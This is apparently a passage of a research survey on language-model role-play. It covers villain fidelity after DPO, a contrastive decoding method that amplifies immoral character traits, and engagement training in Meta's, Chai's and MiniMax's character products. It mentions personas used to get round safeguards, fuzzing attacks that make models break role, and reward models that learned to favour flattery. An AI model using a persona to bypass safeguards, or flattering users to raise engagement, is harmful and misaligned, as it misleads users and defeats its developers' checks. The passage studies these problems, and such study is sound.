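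The version of May 2026 compares famous characters with invented ones, structured profiles with ordinary prose, and moral characters with immoral ones. Fame and format made little difference, while moral disposition made a large one. These are the scores for acting out scenes, on CoSER's scale from 0 to 100:

| Characters | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 33.3 | 38.1 |
| Invented | 35.0 | 42.6 |
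| Moral | 38.1 | 44.8 |
| Immoral | 29.7 | 35.6 |

The first version of the paper emphasized fame more. It reported that famous characters did better in single-question interviews, with Qwen3-235B averaging 4.63 out of 5 for them and 4.45 for invented ones. This advantage disappeared in scenes with several characters and shrank as scenes grew from 6 turns to 24. In the May version, the same model's interview scores are 4.66 and 4.62, so the advantage now looks small even in interviews.

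To test whether morality itself caused the gap, Jun and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite moral profiles as immoral and immoral profiles as moral, without changing names or appearances. With Qwen3-235B, making moral characters immoral lowered their score in scenes from 38.1 to 15.9. Making immoral characters moral raised their score only from 29.7 to 33.1.

The changes go in the expected direction but are lopsided. The rewritten villains scored far below characters who had been villains from the start. An evil Harry Potter conflicts with what the model has learned about him, and the Claude model may also have written unconvincing villains. The original gap of about eight points is probably a better estimate of the effect of morality than the 22-point fall.

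The difficulty also depended on which part of the profile was immoral. Scores changed little when the negative content was in personality traits such as extraversion, and fell most when it was in goals and moral principles. A model apparently has less trouble playing an irritable detective than a calm one who wants to frame an innocent man.

### What changed after DPO

Jun and colleagues then looked for the training stage at which the gap appears. They tested one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

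| After | Overall score, moral | Overall score, immoral | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| DPO | 25.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

The paper reports that DPO widened the overall gap from 4.53 points to 7.63, although the earlier gap is 4.33 when calculated from the paper's own averages. The immoral characters' overall score still rose, because DPO improved the quality of the stories. But their fidelity fell by almost half, while the moral characters' fidelity rose slightly. The later reinforcement learning did little to reverse this.

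This is better evidence than a ranking of different companies' models because it follows one model through its training. But DPO cannot be the whole cause, since the gap existed before it. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to behave like the Assistant, and only a test of the base model could show whether the gap already existed after pre-training. The result comes from a single model family.

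### Amplifying the missing part of a profile

If a model holds back a character's worst traits, a developer can strengthen those traits while the model is writing. Dong and colleagues weaken the default Assistant by comparing the persona with a helpful assistant and amplifying every difference between them. Jun and colleagues adapted this method into field-aware contrastive decoding, which compares the character's full profile with a cleaned copy.

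A small classifier called MoralBERT first marks the immoral fields in a character's profile. The method then removes them, including James Moriarty's goal of building a criminal empire and eliminating his rivals. It keeps his emotional self-control, which isn't immoral by itself. If fewer than six fields remain besides basic facts such as name and age, the method adds back some that cause models little difficulty, such as extraversion.

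The model then runs once with each profile. As in Dong's version, the method adds α times the difference between the two sets of logits to the first set, which here comes from the full profile.

Suppose a nervous accomplice tells Moriarty that he wants to leave, and the reply can begin with either a threat or a courtesy. With the full profile, the threat's logit is 1 lower than the courtesy's, so Moriarty opens with a threat 27% of the time. With the cleaned profile, the threat's logit is 3 lower. If α is 1, the difference becomes −1 + (−1 + 3) = 1 in favour of the threat, and the probability of a threat rises to 73%.

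| Model and method | Overall score, moral | Overall score, immoral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary generation | 24.9 | 18.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with the contrast | 27.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-Small, ordinary generation | 35.0 | 29.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-Small with the contrast | 34.3 | 32.1 | 24.4 |

Immoral characters became much more faithful, while moral ones got little or no worse. The improvement depends on which fields are removed, because when the researchers compared the full profile with one containing only basic facts, Qwen's immoral characters scored 18.4, no better than with ordinary generation.

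Human raters also preferred the contrast. Their scores for immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25 with Qwen, but only from 3.39 to 3.47 with Mistral.

### Dilemmas between role and alignment

*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests which side a model takes when a character's values conflict with ordinary ethics, whereas the studies of villains score how convincing a portrayal is. GPT-4o expanded almost 8,000 one-line character descriptions, such as one of a trade compliance officer, into profiles and scenarios. For each character, it wrote three "alignment values", such as fairness, and a personal value that opposes them. It then wrote an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma for each character, 23,871 in total.

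The model playing the character chooses between two options and explains why. An LLM judge sorts the decisions into four types: following the role (RF), choosing the role after weighing both sides (RC), choosing alignment after weighing both sides (AC), and simply following alignment (AF). The main measure is the share of decisions that favour the role:

(RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF)

GPT-4.1 favoured the role in 58.5% of its decisions (29.0% RF and 29.5% RC), the highest figure among the 17 models in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 12.6%, and only five models favoured the role more than half the time. Some newer models favoured it much less often than older ones from the same company. The figure fell from 51% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 58.5% for GPT-4.1 to 25% for GPT-5.1. Harder dilemmas produced nearly the same results.

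Lai and colleagues conclude that models abandon their characters' values in favour of alignment, but in many cases the ethical option may also be the one that suits the character. One profile describes a community leader who connects her neighbours and reports local problems, yet it assigns her the personal value "champion individual autonomy and personal gain over communal considerations". GPT-4o had to produce a value that opposed fairness and harmony. That value contradicts the rest of her profile, so a model that has her protect the community is arguably playing her well.

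The layout of the test may also have affected the answers. The ethical choice is always option A, and the prompt labels one set of values as "alignment values". A model that tends to pick the first option, or recognises that label, will look more ethical than it is. Shuffling the options and removing the label would show how large this effect is.

The proposed remedy has the same problem. Supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the character puts its own value first raised the share of dilemmas in which Qwen2.5-7B favoured the role from 6–15% to 80–89%, depending on the type of role. But the character chose option B in every example. The model may have learned to respect a character's values, to prefer selfish ones, or just to answer B.

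### Safety training and other explanations

Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and cruelty. The fall in fidelity after DPO supports this explanation, as does the success of the contrast method. That method only amplifies what is already in the profile, so if it produces a better Moriarty, the model must already have been able to play him better than it did.

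Scarce data is another possible explanation. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the full Moral RolePlay dataset, and models may have read fewer examples of them. But egoists make up 27.5%, more than the paragons' 23.6%, and the largest drop in scores occurs at the egoist level. Unless these novels are very unlike the models' training text, scarcity cannot explain most of the decline.

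The judges may also be biased, since they are language models with similar post-training and could mistake a character's cruelty for a flaw in the writing. One of PersonaGym's five tasks rewards characters for not being toxic, so a faithful villain should lose marks on it. Yi and colleagues do not report checking their judge against human ratings. Biased judges may exaggerate the gap between moral and immoral characters, but they don't account for all of it, because it remained when Jun and colleagues had people rate a sample of scenes. Moral characters scored 3.19 and immoral ones 2.69 with Qwen3-8B, and the scores were 3.63 and 3.39 with Mistral-Small.

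A schemer may just be harder to write than a hero, since he has to hide his aims and plan ahead. If so, reasoning before replying should help. But in seven models whose reasoning can be turned on and off, turning it on changed the average villain score from 2.59 to 2.57. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because reasoning could also make a model more cautious.

Post-training therefore seems to be a cause, though nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains. "Safety training" may be too narrow a name for it. A miserly innkeeper who sends a traveller to the stables breaks no safety rule, yet models struggle even with characters that mildly selfish. Training a model to be agreeable would explain the drop for egoistic characters better than training it to refuse harmful requests. DPO on general preference pairs can teach both, so we can't tell from the OLMo result which one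 is responsible.

### The case for keeping some limits

If a user asks a model playing Moriarty how to make a poison, a working recipe is just as dangerous as one from the default Assistant. People already use personas to get around safeguards, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters answered harmful requests more often than the Assistant. A method that amplifies the immoral parts of a profile could make this worse, and Jun and colleagues warn that people could misuse role-playing systems to produce targeted harmful content.

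Changing the weights also risks carrying the new behaviour outside the story. The dilemmas in *RoleCDE* involve nurses, officials and engineers in realistic settings, and the training rewards the model for putting personal values ahead of fairness or the law. Lai and colleagues checked that their trained models could still reason, recall facts and imitate a character's style. The work on emergent misalignment gives a reason to test whether the models also give worse advice without an assigned persona, but they did not report such a test.

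These risks do not justify making every character nice. Yi and colleagues call for training that distinguishes harmful content from fictional wickedness, and the two are often easy to tell apart. Joffrey can order an execution and Maeve can lie to Erawan without giving the user anything dangerous. Moriarty can plan a poisoning while the chemistry stays vague, as in most detective novels. Even good characters need some freedom to behave badly. Valjean steals the bishop's silver and lives for years under a false name, and *ANIMASK* would label both as crossing a line.

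A developer can therefore limit what the text would let someone do in the real world and leave the character's motives alone. One way is to have the model reply in character, then check the reply separately for usable instructions, threats against real people and encouragement of self-harm. The check will make mistakes, especially when a user hides a real request inside a story, but a developer can correct them without softening the villain's character.

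## Characters in products tuned for engagement

Companies that run character chatbots also want to increase engagement, which is how often and how much people use a product. More convincing characters can raise engagement, but flattery or pictures might work just as well.

Meta has published the most detailed account of this kind of training. People create AI characters on its platforms and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind those characters, all built on Llama 3.1. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight over the following eight months.

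### Meta's training cycle

Conversations with one version supply the training data for the next:

1. Meta samples real conversations, after filtering out private and unsafe material, and removes near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, however popular it is.
2. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation, then rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases. In a separate task, they chat with a character, mildly challenge it, and flag replies that violate its description. If both available replies fail, they write a better one.
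3. Bradley-Terry reward models learn from the rankings. Their input includes the character's description and the conversation so far.
4. The reward model picks the best of several replies to each sampled message, and the new chat model learns to imitate those replies. A small round of DPO fixes urgent problems of safety and style, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards replies that score as engaging.
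5. In an A/B test, Meta gives the new model to a random group of users for seven days and compares them with a group that still has the old one.

The test measures breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user takes part. If people chat on two days a week, an 8.8% increase brings that to about 2.2 days. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who use the characters. Depth can fall without anyone chatting less, because a better model may attract casual users who send only a few messages.

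| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward model's preference for the new version, users' chats | The same, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
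| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight released models raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Seven models improved on each measure taken separately, but only six improved on both, and only four did so by clearly more than the margin of error.

Some of the gains also had little to do with how the characters talk. V9 was the first version to offer pictures on request, and in an A/B test this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, roughly all of V9's gain. V10 began sending pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason it improved.

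V12 is a case of overfitting. The reward model strongly preferred its replies in users' chats, but users did not engage more. Meta then set a limit of 65% on the reward model's preference for a new version. The paper reports that later versions stayed within this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The wide gap between the last two columns for V12 looks like a better warning sign than the high score alone, though this is based on only one failure.

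### Which signals Meta kept

Users also leave evidence of what they like without any annotator. Meta trained models to predict five signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It kept only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up. Even these serve just as extra scores when the system picks replies to imitate, because as direct rewards in reinforcement learning they were too easy to exploit:

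- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- Romantic role-play and requests for pictures attract different proportions of positive reactions. A predictor can therefore score the type of conversation and ignore the quality of the reply.
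- A user who was already pleased makes the next reply look good, whatever it contains.

The annotators' rankings are noisy too. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of replies. The trained reward model matched about 71% of their unanimous choices, compared with 67% for a model without that training. Both models matched the choice of a single randomly picked annotator only about 60% of the time.

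This process fits the model to users in aggregate rather than to each user, because the reward model has no record of an individual's tastes beyond the current conversation. Annotators choose the more engaging reply, which may not be the one the character would give, so their rankings do not measure fidelity. Only the separate task of flagging violations protects the character directly.

### Whether engagement and fidelity agree

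In the paper's summary, Nie and colleagues report two improvements in what they call steerability, alongside the engagement gains. Instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and instruction violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. They conclude that engagement and instruction following "need not be in conflict".

The dates weaken this argument, because nearly all of the improvement came before the launch and the large engagement gains came after it. The first figure compares V2 with V7, and the second compares V2 with V8. Between V8 and V14, instruction following rose only from 81.1% to 86.7%.

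That measure is IFEval, a general test of whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify. It does not test personality, and the ordinary Llama 70B model already scored 87.5% on it. Violations measure persona fidelity more closely because they include a wrong tone or a missing trait. An LLM judge counted them in conversations where people mildly challenged the characters. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell much less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

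Meta trained its model both to engage users and to stay in character. Annotators flagged replies that breached the character's description and rewrote bad replies, so violations would probably fall whether or not engagement training helped. The results show that a company can improve both when it collects labels for both. The paper does not compare this model with one trained without the violation labels, so it cannot show whether engagement training alone makes characters more or less faithful.

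The characters also appear to have become warmer. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8, and the share rated cooperative rose from 75% in V3 to 91% in V8. Nie and colleagues count both as improvements. Since violations fell over the same period, most of this warmth probably suited the characters, many of whom may be friendly by design. But an average over all characters can hide a surly one who has become pleasant, which separate results for characters with hostile descriptions would show.

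### What keeps people coming back

Chai, a chatbot app with millions of users, tried a simpler approach, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Chai took every label from users' behaviour rather than from annotators. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote four possible replies, and a small reward model chose which to send.

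They compared three kinds of label. One marked a reply as good if the conversation continued, another if the user did not press the button for a different reply, and the third only if both were true. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
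| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding longer conversations lengthened them, but avoiding disappointing replies did more to bring users back. The choice of engagement measure therefore affects what a character learns. Labels based on whether the user continues also count the last replies of every conversation as failures, even when it makes sense for the conversation to end, as when an innkeeper wishes a tired guest good night.

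Star ratings were less useful, since 84% were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies produced no clear gain. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Irvine and colleagues did not measure fidelity to the character, so we can't tell whether people rejected replies for being out of character or for being dull.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) included measures of fidelity in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*. They collected 53 pairs of models from A/B tests on a public role-play platform. In each pair, one model had retained more of its users than the other on at least six of seven days. They sampled 1,000 conversations per model and checked which of nine qualities distinguished the models with higher retention.

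The length of replies mattered most. It also helped to describe actions and surroundings, express personal feelings and opinions, and stay consistent with the character's personality. Neither empathy nor consistency with the facts in the profile had a significant effect. Surprisingly, the more successful models repeated themselves more, mostly in their descriptions of the scene.

This is modest evidence that users reward one part of fidelity. The models differed in many ways at once, and the study examined each quality separately. An excerpt gains a point on the personality score for showing one of the character's traits and loses a point for a contradiction. Longer replies have more room to show traits, so some of the apparent benefit of personality could come from length. The result for facts is weak because only 14% of the excerpts touched on the character's personal facts, while 88% showed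 personality. Users therefore had few chances to notice a factual mistake.

Reply length may not affect engagement in every product. Meta's average reply shrank from 68 tokens in V8 to 45 in V15 while engagement rose. Long replies may suit people writing a story together better than people chatting on a phone.

### A role-play model without engagement rewards

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, published in September 2026, sets out aims that do not include engagement. Its developers wanted a model that follows a character's settings without careful prompting, keeps a stable format and length, has knowledge of the game's world, and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

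They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play 25 characters in conversations with simulated players, then trained their model on those conversations. Before training, they deleted from each profile any item that the character never showed in the conversation, so that the model would not learn to ignore parts of a profile.

Reinforcement learning then gave a reply a reward of 1 if it used the correct format, contained between 1 and 100 characters of text outside its action descriptions, and did not closely repeat an earlier sentence. A reply that broke any of these rules received 0. A final stage transferred the new abilities back into the original model because the earlier training had damaged skills such as using software tools.

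These are the results out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter model playing characters from the game's world:

| Stage | Consistency with the character | Diversity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 61.5 | 93.8 |
| After imitating conversations | 90.9 | 88.1 | 77.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Final model | 92.1 | 97.4 | 100 |

The conversations made the characters more consistent, and the rules then fixed repetition and length without reducing that consistency. No rule rewards pleasing the player, so this training doesn't directly push characters to become nicer. But the rules don't reward staying true to the character either, so a cheerful innkeeper could satisfy all three as easily as a gruff one.

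The report also tested M2-her, a rival that does learn from user preferences. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how the company built M2-her for its role-play apps Talkie and Xingye. Annotators act as users inside the apps, and the training uses signals such as their likes, requests for another reply, and time spent.

On a broad set of characters, M2-her scored 87.8 for consistency and the final KuaiRP model scored 86.1. On characters from the game's world, which only KuaiRP had trained on, M2-her scored 89.2 and KuaiRP scored 92.1. Preference training evidently did not make M2-her much less faithful on this test, but the two models differ in size and data, so the comparison cannot isolate that training's effect.

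### Characters who become too agreeable

MiniMax uses the *tsundere*, a stock anime figure who hides affection behind hostility, to show how agreeableness can ruin a character. If a user asks "Do you like me?", she might scoff or call the user annoying, but "Yes, I really like you" would be out of character. Many replies could be right, but this one is clearly wrong, so the company built its tests to find errors instead of scoring how good a reply is.

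MiniMax also warns against training on raw user feedback, which made its models either learn extreme, low-quality habits or drift towards an average character. This drift is a problem because even obscure characters on its apps have loyal followings who value their peculiarities. When MiniMax replaced a model with one it considered better, some long-term users felt that a familiar character had lost its voice and switched back to the old model. The company gives no figures for these observations, but they suggest that portraying a character unfaithfully can reduce engagement.

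Other users work hard to keep characters accurate. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examined posts about the app Character.AI and found that 1,441 of them (6.4%) describe ways to do this. People write detailed personalities, supply sample dialogue and edit replies that are nearly right. People who post about an app may care more about accuracy than the typical user does.

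*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), however, argues that optimizing for engagement can make sycophancy worse, and cites OpenAI's explanation of why it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. The paper adds that even careful ratings by professionals encourage sycophancy, so replacing users' clicks with annotators' ratings may not remove the problem. Meta's finding about thumbs-up and flattery, based on data from a character product, supports this argument.

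Models can give in to users even without being trained for engagement. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapted fuzzing, which tests software with many generated inputs, to find users who could make a model break its role. GPT-5-mini played the users in eight-turn conversations. Breaches clustered where the role required the model to refuse what the user wanted. Qwen3-32B, playing a tutor who must not hand over complete solutions, clearly broke that rule in 84% of conversations. The search looks for situations likely to cause failure, so ordinary users would probably see fewer breaches.

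The same study included a menacing game character, who had to stay in character but respect a player's safety signals. Qwen and Gemma ignored those signals in about 60% of conversations, so models don't always yield to the player. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on which trained habit the role conflicts with, such as helpfulness for the tutor and caution for Claude's villain.

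A character's own personality also matters. Shah and Mishra (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 275 personas to 13 small open models and found that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. For a kind and timid character, some of this may be faithful role-play. The result doesn't show that characters become more agreeable than their profiles describe.

None of these studies tests whether disagreeable characters soften during engagement training. A company with old model versions could easily test this by replaying the same provocations to the same gruff, proud or hostile characters before and after each update. Judges who know the profiles could then compare the replies separately for consistency and attractiveness, as the annotators for Fang and colleagues did.
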